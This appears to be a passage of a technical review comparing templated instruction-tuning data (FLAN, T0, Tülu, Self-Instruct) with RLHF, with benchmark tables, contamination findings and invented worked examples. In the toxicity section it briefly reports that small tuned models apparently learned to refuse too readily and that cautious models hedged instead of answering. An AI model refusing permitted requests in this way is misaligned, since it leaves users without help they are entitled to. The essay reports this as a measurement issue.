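*Self-Instruct*, a paper from outside OpenAI, supports the main result. It tested models on 252 requests of the kind a user might make, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. The people who wrote the requests also rated the answers, on a four-level scale from satisfying to irrelevant or invalid. The models included two versions of GPT-3 tuned for the paper, one on T0's data and one on Super-NaturalInstructions, and three versions of InstructGPT. The two templated models did better than plain GPT-3 but worse than the earliest InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained that version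 on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning, so here again there is a gap even without reinforcement learning.

The same test included GPT-3 tuned on its own output. Starting from 175 tasks written by hand, the researchers used GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 instructions, with inputs and answers. When one of them checked 200 examples, only 58% had an acceptable answer. Yet the model trained on this data beat both templated models by a large margin, and came within 5 percentage points of the earliest InstructGPT in the share of answers that were at least acceptable. Templated tasks have much more reliable answers, so the generated data probably helped because its requests were closer to what users ask. This is better evidence for OpenAI's explanation than OpenAI's own experiment, although the people who devised the method also wrote the test requests and judged the answers.

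Correct answers still mattered. Training GPT-3 on the generated data improved its performance by a further 10% when the newest InstructGPT had rewritten the answers.

### One base model, twelve datasets

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on each of twelve public instruction collections. They put all the data into the same chat format and trained for two passes over each collection. They sampled 100,000 examples from Flan 2022.

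AlpacaEval measures open-ended helpfulness on 805 requests. For each one, GPT-4 chooses between the tuned model's answer and an answer from Davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. The win rate therefore compares the tuned model with an assistant trained on human feedback, though the two have different base models.

In the table, answer length is the average number of tokens in the training answers. Math is the share of grade-school word problems the model answers correctly. Coding is the estimated share of programming problems the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

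| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Answer length | MMLU | Math | Coding | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Existing datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan 2022 | Existing datasets | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Chain-of-thought part of Flan 2022 | Existing datasets, people | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
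| Dolly | People | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant | People | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 24 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 23.9 | 8.4 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 68 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
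| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | Various chat systems | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

Of the twelve training sets, Flan 2022 produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate on open-ended requests. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chat systems that users posted online, came within 1.3 points of it on MMLU and won 70.5% of the open-ended comparisons. A model can therefore do well on exam questions and still give answers that almost never beat an assistant's.

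### What the win rates measure

The gap between 3.2% and 70.5% probably reflects answer length as well as helpfulness. Answers in ShareGPT are more than eleven times as long as those in Flan 2022, and a tuned model tends to write answers about as long as those it trained on. In the table, the three collections whose answers average over 150 tokens have win rates above 58%, and no other collection exceeds 22%.

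GPT-4 also seems to favor long and varied text. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in a model's answers. They replaced GPT-4 with a rule that picks the answer with more distinct tokens. The rule overestimated most models' win rates, but it accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's results.

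The researchers think GPT-4 was judging more than length, and length can be part of what makes an answer good. A human judge would also mark down a one-sentence response to a request for a story. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers probably inflates ShareGPT's lead, but it's unlikely to account for a win rate as low as Flan's. Comparing only answers of similar length would better show how much of the lead would remain, but the study doesn't include such a comparison.

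The source of the answers is another difference. Stronger models, tuned by their own developers as assistants, wrote much of the data with high win rates, so a LLaMA trained on it partly copies their work. Two comparisons within the table help to judge how much this matters:

- Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca contain the same 52,000 requests, but Davinci-003 answered the first set and GPT-4 the second. The win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%. The variety of requests was identical, so OpenAI's explanation in terms of what people ask for can't be complete. The answers matter as well, through their quality, their length or their resemblance to what a GPT-4 judge would write.
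- People wrote Open Assistant from scratch, and it reached 58.1%. Good results on this test therefore don't require copying a stronger model. But people also wrote Dolly, with answers less than half as long, and it reached only 13.7%.

Self-Instruct's lead over Super-NaturalInstructions depends heavily on the judge and the opponent. In the earlier human ratings, GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct clearly beat GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions. With LLaMA as the base model, GPT-4 as the judge and Davinci-003 as the opponent, Self-Instruct scored 5.0% and Super-NaturalInstructions 4.2%. The choice of requests is probably not the main reason for the smaller gap, because AlpacaEval includes all 252 requests from the earlier test. Two weak models can both lose nearly every time to an opponent as strong as Davinci-003, which hides any difference between them.

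Wang, Ivison and colleagues also had 18 researchers and students compare three pairs of models on 332 requests. None of the models was trained only on templated tasks. The closest was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on a "human mixture" of Flan 2022, its chain-of-thought data, Dolly and Open Assistant. The judges preferred another LLaMA of the same size whose training data also included answers from OpenAI's models.

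The judges also decided whether each answer was acceptable by itself, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture had a higher GPT-4 win rate (48.6%) than the 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture (43.4%), but the human judges found the 65-billion-parameter model's answers acceptable more often. An answer can thus be preferred over another even though it contains more mistakes. Human judgments have limits too, since pairs of judges agreed on which answer was better only 72% of the time, with partial credit for ties.

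### A controlled comparison from 2025

Newer base models have seen far more text, some of it probably from assistants, so they might respond differently to templated tasks. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned ten base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets to keep the amount of data equal. Three of the datasets were subsets of FLAN-style data. The twelve tests covered mathematics, coding, knowledge, exams and open-ended requests.

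Alpaca and UltraChat, a collection of generated conversations, generally improved the models, while the FLAN subsets made them worse on most tests. The exception was a gain on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that was also in one of the FLAN subsets, so that gain is ordinary supervised learning. These results seem less favorable to FLAN than those of the 2023 study, where Flan 2022 gave the best MMLU score.

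However, the two studies used "FLAN" to mean different things. Harada and colleagues' subsets covered factual questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, with two to five datasets in each. None had the range of tasks that made Flan 2022 effective, and a thousand examples is a very small sample. When the researchers trained three of the models on 20,000 examples per dataset, they found no consistent improvement, so sample size may matter less than range. Their experiment is good evidence that a small, narrow set of templated questions is a poor way to tune a modern base model, but weaker evidence about a broad collection.

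Harada and colleagues also found that datasets tended to produce larger gains when the base model had low perplexity on them, meaning that it predicted their text well. The average length of the text was only modestly related to the gains, so length may matter less across a range of tests than it does when GPT-4 compares two answers. All of this training was supervised, so the study doesn't compare templated tasks with RLHF.

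### Cost and access

These comparisons leave out some practical advantages of templated tasks. The datasets are public, so other researchers can inspect them, remove parts and repeat the training. InstructGPT's data came from private customers, and *Self-Instruct* points out that this secrecy left the data's role in InstructGPT's success poorly understood.

Multitask instruction tuning saves mainly on human work. Others had already paid to label the public datasets, and a template turns thousands of their records into training examples. OpenAI had to screen, train and supervise people to write thousands of answers and rank four to nine outputs for each of tens of thousands of prompts.

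The difference in computing is smaller in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9, and training InstructGPT took 60. FLAN's tuning comes to about 2.3 by a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token. Even InstructGPT, the largest of the three tuning runs, used less than 2% of the compute needed to pretrain GPT-3.

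### The alignment tax

Templated tasks may also have the advantage of preserving or improving performance on standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training made GPT-3 worse on several of these benchmarks. They called this kind of loss, which comes from training a model to behave as people want, an "alignment tax", and worried that a high one would lead people to use less aligned models.

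To reduce the loss, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Training then raises the value of

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the answer from the model π, and r is the reward model's score. The β term penalizes π for moving too far from π₀, the demonstration-tuned model where reinforcement learning starts. The last term rewards π for predicting z, a passage of pretraining text. Setting γ to 0 removes this last term, and InstructGPT used γ = 27.8.

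The table gives zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The first two rows use F1, the third uses BLEU, and the last two use accuracy.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstration-tuned | Reinforcement learning, γ = 0 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
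| RTE | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Reinforcement learning without pretraining text lowered the SQuAD 2.0 score by about 21 points and the translation score by about 15. Mixing in that text recovered most of the loss. In tests on a smaller model, raising the penalty coefficient β instead did not restore the scores, even at 100 times its usual value.

The alignment tax, the drop in benchmark scores after training on human feedback, comes partly from demonstration tuning. On DROP, nearly all of InstructGPT's loss had already appeared after that stage. Not every score fell, and reinforcement learning raised the RTE score by more than 10 points.

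Some of the zero-shot loss may also reflect the form of the answers, since a correct answer written as a full sentence gets a low F1 score when the reference answer is two words. With solved examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 69.9 on SQuAD 2.0, within 0.2 points of GPT-3, and 33.3 on DROP, compared with GPT-3's 35.3. If InstructGPT had lost the ability to answer these questions, a few examples could hardly have restored it.

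Ouyang and colleagues don't give benchmark scores for their FLAN and T0 models, so there is no direct measurement of whether templated tasks would have avoided the tax on the same GPT-3. The LLaMA experiments are the nearest substitute. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on Flan 2022 improved its scores on MMLU, math, BIG-Bench Hard and questions in several languages, but cut its coding score from 28.6 to 16.8. Training it on ShareGPT lowered the score on questions in several languages from 43.2 to 30.5 and improved the scores on the other four benchmarks.

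Training on templated tasks can thus also reduce performance on some benchmarks, as FLAN's large drop on ReCoRD had already suggested. Models trained this way also have an advantage on many standard benchmarks, because their training data contains the same kinds of task. FLAN, for example, trains on reading comprehension and translation, the tasks where InstructGPT's performance fell most.

### Truthfulness and harmful output

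InstructGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3. On customers' requests that had to be answered using only a given text, such as summaries, it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is weaker. An automatic scorer rated 25% of GPT-3's answers and 69% of InstructGPT's as both truthful and informative, but the researchers learned that this scorer overstated the gains. Human raters found a small but significant improvement. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the peer-reviewed version they wrote only that it did so more often.

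InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but the difference disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. During training, labelers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT showed no clear improvement on two tests of social bias.

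For templated tasks, the best evidence again comes from Wang, Ivison and colleagues. They gave the tuned LLaMA models prompts designed to draw out hateful text about 14 groups of people, and used a classifier to judge the output. They also ran TruthfulQA with an automatic scorer. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter models.

| Training data | Toxic outputs | Truthful and informative answers |
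|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 26.2% |
| Flan 2022 | 61.4% | 33.4% |
| Open Assistant | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 1.2% | 56.7% |
| ShareGPT | 2.5% | 60.0% |

Flan 2022 helped a little on both measures, but far less than conversations written by people or by other assistants. This is unsurprising, because a collection of benchmark tasks contains few examples of someone declining a harmful request. The toxicity results are also unstable. Open Assistant's rate was 39.2% with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 5.2% with the larger one.

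A model can achieve a very low toxicity rate by refusing too many requests. ChatGPT produced toxic text for 27.7% of these prompts, much more often than the LLaMA models trained on ShareGPT, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had learned to refuse too readily. Caution also affected scores on TruthfulQA, where larger models stated more correct facts but more often hedged or declined to give an informative answer.

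None of these experiments directly compares templated tasks with RLHF on truthfulness or harm. OpenAI tested GPT-3 and its own tuned models on both, but reports no such results for the versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0. The LLaMA models all learned by supervised training, though some trained on the outputs of assistants that had been tuned with RLHF.

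## Combining templated tasks with other training data

A model tuned only on templated tasks makes a poor assistant, but developers still mix these tasks with conversations in supervised fine-tuning or add them to the last part of pretraining. Someone who needs a model for only one narrow task can also start from one already tuned on templated tasks. Several groups report how much templated data they used, but fewer have measured what it contributed.

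### Templated tasks in the Tülu mixtures

Tülu is a series of assistants that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington train on public data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues built the first after comparing twelve datasets, none of which was best on every test. They combined seven collections: Flan 2022, its chain-of-thought part, Dolly, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. For Tülu 2, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues halved the Flan data to make the mixture smaller. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a much larger third mixture.

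| Version | Training examples | From Flan 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 1 | 490,445 | 200,000, half of them chain-of-thought | 41% |
| Tülu 2 | 326,154 | 100,000, half of them chain-of-thought | 31% |
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | 89,982 | 10% |

Flan's share of the training mixture fell between Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, mainly because the rest of the mixture grew. Tülu 2 also includes 30,000 examples from Open-Orca, which adds model-written explanations to Flan data, and Tülu 3 also reuses 12,141 Flan prompts for preference training.

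Counting examples overstates Flan's influence on training, however, because its answers are much shorter than ShareGPT's. The two Flan parts supply 41% of the examples in Tülu 1 but, judging from the average answer lengths given earlier, less than a tenth of the answer tokens.

How much this matters depends on how the training software averages the loss. Suppose two examples have n₁ and n₂ answer tokens and total losses l₁ and l₂. Processing them together gives

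L = (l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

while processing them separately and then averaging gives

L = (l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂) / 2

If a batch contains a single-token label and a 299-token chat reply, the label gets 1/300 of the weight when the loss is averaged over all tokens, and half when it is averaged within each answer first. Tülu 3 reports that a widely used library switched between these formulas depending on how it split up a batch. Tülu 3 instead sums the loss so that every token counts equally, which generally worked better on its early mixtures. Short templated answers that make up 10% of the examples then have much less than 10% of the influence.

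### What the Flan data adds to a mixture

Tülu 3's main ablations removed real conversations, safety data, persona-based data and math data, but not Flan, so the effect of leaving Flan out can only be estimated from less direct comparisons.

The table compares 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models from the first Tülu study. As before, the human mixture leaves out the collections with model-written answers, and the win rate is against Davinci-003.

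| Training data | Math | Questions in several languages | Coding | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | |
| ShareGPT alone | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Full Tülu 1 mixture | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on the full mixture scored 13.5 points higher on math and 15.1 points higher on multilingual questions than the model trained on ShareGPT alone, but its win rate was 14 points lower. The math gain probably comes from Flan's chain-of-thought data, which produced the highest math score of the twelve datasets. The multilingual gain is harder to attribute, because Dolly alone did nearly as well as the Flan data.

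The math gain is also partly ordinary supervised learning. Ivison and colleagues report that Flan's chain-of-thought data contains the training set of GSM8K, the benchmark behind the math scores. Tülu 2's mixture has less of this data than Tülu 1's, which they say is likely why it did worse on GSM8K. With Llama 2 as the base model for both mixtures, the score fell from 37.0 to 34.0 at 7 billion parameters, from 53.0 to 46.0 at 13 billion and from 74.5 to 73.0 at 70 billion. The win rate rose at all three sizes, by up to 11 points. Many other parts of the mixture also changed, so these differences don't measure the effect of Flan alone.

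Cutting Flan's share further did little visible harm. Tülu 3's developers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 separately on the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 mixtures. The scores were almost the same on MMLU (61.8 and 62.1) and on the reading comprehension test DROP (61.7 and 61.3), while the GSM8K score rose from 60.4 to 76.2. The comparison doesn't show whether about 90,000 Flan examples are enough for MMLU and DROP or whether those tests hardly depend on Flan.

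A later training stage can also undo some of the mixture's gains. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At 70 billion parameters, DPO raised the model's win rate from 86.6% to 95.1% but lowered its score on a multilingual question-answering test from 53.6 to 35.8. That test measures word overlap with short reference answers, so longer replies may explain part of the drop.

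### Flan data late in pretraining

Some developers now introduce templated tasks before fine-tuning, during midtraining. This is a short stage at the end of pretraining in which the model trains on a smaller, better selection of text while the learning rate falls to zero. The best-documented cases are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data and code.

In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) prepared a pool of 17 billion tokens of Flan data for OLMo 2 and sampled midtraining mixtures of three sizes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces their composition. Flan makes up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mixture, 16.7% of the 100-billion-token mixture and 11.3% of the 300-billion-token mixture, which uses the pool twice. A single run on the 100-billion-token mixture includes more templated text than T0's entire tuning run.

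Before settling on these proportions, Walsh and colleagues tested smaller amounts. They started each run from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on 50 billion tokens. "Instruction data" here means Flan plus a much smaller set of questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums.

| Midtraining mixture | Multiple-choice average | Average on written answers | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
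|---|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Web, code and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Web, reference text and instruction data | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Web, reference text and math | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Web, reference text, math and instruction data | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in the instruction data, which included Flan at 6.7% of the mixture. Adding the instruction data changed the first three scores by less than a point and lowered the GSM8K score by 5.5 points. The GSM8K sample has only 200 problems, so that drop is 11 problems and could be due to chance. The instruction data seemed to help much more when the mixture had no math data, raising the GSM8K score from 28.5 to 46.0. But that mixture also lacked most of the code and several reference sources,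 so the rise may have other causes.

The next model, Olmo 3, uses less Flan. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 5 billion of the model's 100 billion midtraining tokens come from the same Flan subset. To limit compute, the developers tested candidate datasets by training on a small mixture, typically half new data and half web text, and comparing the result with training on web text alone. They report that Flan improved question answering in these tests but give no figure.

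They also ran a full-length comparison on an intermediate mixture, with and without all instruction data and "thinking traces", model-written records of step-by-step reasoning. The average benchmark score was 50.7 with this material and 48.8 without it. The largest difference was in math, where the score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. Thinking traces make up a larger share of the final mixture than Flan does, and they are a more likely source of the math gain. Written question answering, where Flan should help most, improved by 1.4 points.

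Even this small gain may be inflated. Flan consists largely of benchmark data in templates, so it can contain questions that developers later use as tests. Olmo 3 ran the comparison before removing test material from the mixture, and later found that Flan was one of the most contaminated sources, even though this subset had already been filtered for OLMo 2. Some of the leaks were complete validation or test sets. For example, Flan can include DROP's validation set, which researchers use for testing because the test answers are hidden. Removing the overlapping material lowered the scores on DROP and SQuAD considerably, but some other contaminated benchmarks showed no inflation. The cleaning also removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so part of the decline on DROP may come from less practice on that kind of question rather than less memorization.

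The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a much larger effect of instruction data. It compares two runs from the same checkpoint that differed only in whether the data included 7% instruction data while the learning rate fell. The run with instruction data scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, with similar gains on science questions, math and coding. According to the report, a gain of this size could reorder public leaderboards. Instruction data need not be templated tasks, so this result doesn't show that Flan would have the same effect.

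Olmo 3 gives evidence that more instruction data is not always better. A mixture with extra web, question-answering and instruction data, but no math, code or thinking traces, scored 72.5 on written question answering, against 73.1 for the final mixture, and 27.5 on math, against 57.3.

Formatting also matters at this stage. Chat data usually contains special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. When Olmo 3's developers left these tokens in, the model produced them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0 because the scoring program could no longer extract the answers. The developers replaced the tokens with blank lines and waited until fine-tuning to introduce them.

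These practices make it harder to test generalization. Olmo 3 Base, for example, was already trained on Flan, so a researcher who tunes it on some templated tasks and tests it on others can't assume the test tasks are new to the model. FLAN's and T0's developers had to worry about test examples that happened to be on web pages. Anyone repeating their experiments now also has to check whether the base model's developers deliberately included the tasks in its training data.

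### A starting checkpoint for one task

A model tuned on many tasks can be a better starting point than the base model for someone who needs only one task. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 (T5 already tuned on Flan 2022) on single tasks. Flan-T5 reached its best score with less training, and that score was higher than T5's.

This use avoids most of the problems that templated tasks cause in a chat assistant. Short answers are an advantage when the output should be a label, and the model's ability to follow unusual instructions doesn't matter much because the instruction is always the same. Earlier training has taught Flan-T5 to answer a question with a valid label, so the new examples can teach the distinctions that matter in this task.

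Flan-T5 outperforms T5, but it may not outperform newer small models. Those models have usually been trained on far more text than T5, and their midtraining may have included Flan data. Flan-T5 is best treated as an inexpensive candidate to test against them.

### Model-written instructions

FLAN and T0 relied on people for variety and on existing labeled datasets. Self-Instruct, released in December 2022, instead used a language model to generate the tasks. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a dissertation that also covers Super-NaturalInstructions and Tülu, presents Self-Instruct as a way for a model to improve itself with its own data.

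The procedure has five steps:

1. People write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and an example.
2. GPT-3 receives eight instructions from the pool and continues the list with new ones. Six of the eight come from the seed tasks and two from its own earlier output.
3. GPT-3 writes inputs and answers for each new instruction. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise most inputs tend to fit the same label.
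4. A program discards any instruction whose ROUGE-L overlap with an existing one is 70 or more, along with tasks that a text model can't do, such as those about images.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on the results, which come to about 82,000 examples.

The filter in step 4 enforces variety but doesn't check whether the answers are right. This helps explain how the data could contain so many bad answers and still beat T0's data and Super-NaturalInstructions in the human evaluation described earlier.

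Unnatural Instructions, from the same month, used a similar approach with Davinci-002, a stronger model that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. The version that Wang, Ivison and colleagues used has 68,478 examples. In their comparison, it raised LLaMA's MMLU score while Self-Instruct lowered it, and they suspect that Self-Instruct's data did badly because an untuned GPT-3 generated it. Later collections such as Alpaca, which used Davinci-003, applied similar methods with different models.

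By the time of Tülu 3, model-written requests had become a much larger source of variety than Flan. A model asked repeatedly for new problems tends to repeat the same few patterns. To avoid this, Tülu 3 used about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked a model for a problem suited to each one. This produced about 285,000 training examples in math, coding and following precise instructions, or 30% of the mixture.

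The benefit of the persona-based data depended on the skill. Without it, the score on IFEval, which checks precise requirements such as the number of paragraphs, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Templated tasks could not easily have taught this skill, because few benchmark datasets ask for an answer with exactly three paragraphs. The coding score fell by about 2 points, and the GSM8K score did not fall, perhaps because the mixture still contained other math data.

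### How many examples are enough

While some developers were collecting hundreds of thousands of examples, *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) argued that about a thousand carefully chosen ones are enough to turn a strong base model into an assistant. This is plausible if the model learned most of its skills in pretraining and only needs to learn how to present them, as FLAN's results on translation and trivia suggested.

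Some later evidence also favors small sets. Harada and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from larger samples of each dataset. Tülu 3 reports a similar limit in preference training. Expanding a set of about 64,000 prompts to 383,000 pairs by reusing prompts with different answers hardly changed average performance.

In Tülu 3, performance improved when preference training used more distinct prompts. The average score also kept rising as models were fine-tuned on larger samples of the full supervised mixture, up to all 939,344 examples, with the proportions held fixed. GSM8K scores improved greatly, but truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA, got worse. Both results concern adding more examples of the same kind.

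Removing particular kinds of data shows more clearly why breadth can matter. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The win rate is from a newer version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length.

| Training data | Average of all tests | GSM8K | Harder math (MATH) | Safety | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 93.1 | 12.4 |
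| Without math data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 93.5 | 12.0 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 74.7 | 12.4 |
| Without real conversations (WildChat) | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 95.2 | 7.5 |

Five runs on the full mixture with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so these drops are larger than the variation between runs. Each kind of data mostly affected the skill it targeted. A thousand examples could teach a consistent conversational style, but they could hardly cover math, safety and the other skills well enough to match these results.

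The two positions are more compatible than they seem. In the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, adding new tasks continued to help after adding more examples per task had stopped helping. In Wu and colleagues' study, the training sets were all the same size, and the range of requests helped explain the results. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to a training set's usefulness unless one also knows how many different skills the examples cover.

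Model size may matter too. Tülu 2's mixture improved on Tülu 1's by an average of 13% at 7 billion parameters but only 1% at 70 billion. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the quality of the instruction data may become less important as models improve. If so, a small set that works well with a large model could be a bad choice for a small one. Tülu 2's mixture combined LIMA's 1,030 examples with data from many other sources.

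### Choosing for a classifier and for an assistant

In one invented case, Ana works for a city government and wants a model to sort incoming emails into six departments. She has 1,000 emails that staff have already sorted, and nobody will chat with the model. In another invented case, Ben wants an assistant that answers museum visitors' questions, drafts replies and looks up facts in exhibition notes.

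Ana should start with templated tasks. She sets aside 200 emails for testing and writes one template that contains the email, a question and the list of departments. She tries Flan-T5 without training, then fine-tunes it on 100, 400 and 800 emails, and does the same with a current small model. Suppose Flan-T5 gets 68% right without training, 86% after 100 emails, 91% after 400 and 92% after 800. Doubling the training emails from 400 to 800 gets only 2 more of the 200 test emails right, so labeling more would probably not be worth the effort. If the newer model also reaches 92% with the same data, she can choose whichever is cheaper to run. She has no reason to add conversations or preference training.

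Ben's most important choice is the base model. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on the same Tülu 1 mixture, the average score ranged from 22.2 with OPT to 45.7 with Llama 2. He should also check whether the developers of his base model included Flan in midtraining, since adding it again might not help much.

Most of Ben's fine-tuning data should be conversations and written answers like those he wants the model to produce. He could start with 30,000 examples, 3,000 of them from Flan. This matches Tülu 3's 10% share, which is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has shown that it is the best amount. He should choose Flan tasks that match the job, such as answering questions from a passage. He also needs to check licenses, because the datasets inside Flan may have different terms from the collection itself.

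He then trains a second model, replacing the Flan examples with 3,000 more conversations so that both training sets are the same size. He tests both models on 200 questions about the exhibition notes and has colleagues compare the two models' replies to 200 ordinary requests. If the model with Flan answers 172 of the factual questions correctly and the other 151, and colleagues prefer each model's replies about equally often, Ben should keep the Flan data. If the factual scores are 165 and 163 and colleagues prefer the replies of the model without Flan, he should leave it out. If he later adds preference training, he should repeat the factual test, since Tülu 2 lost much of its score on short answers at that stage.
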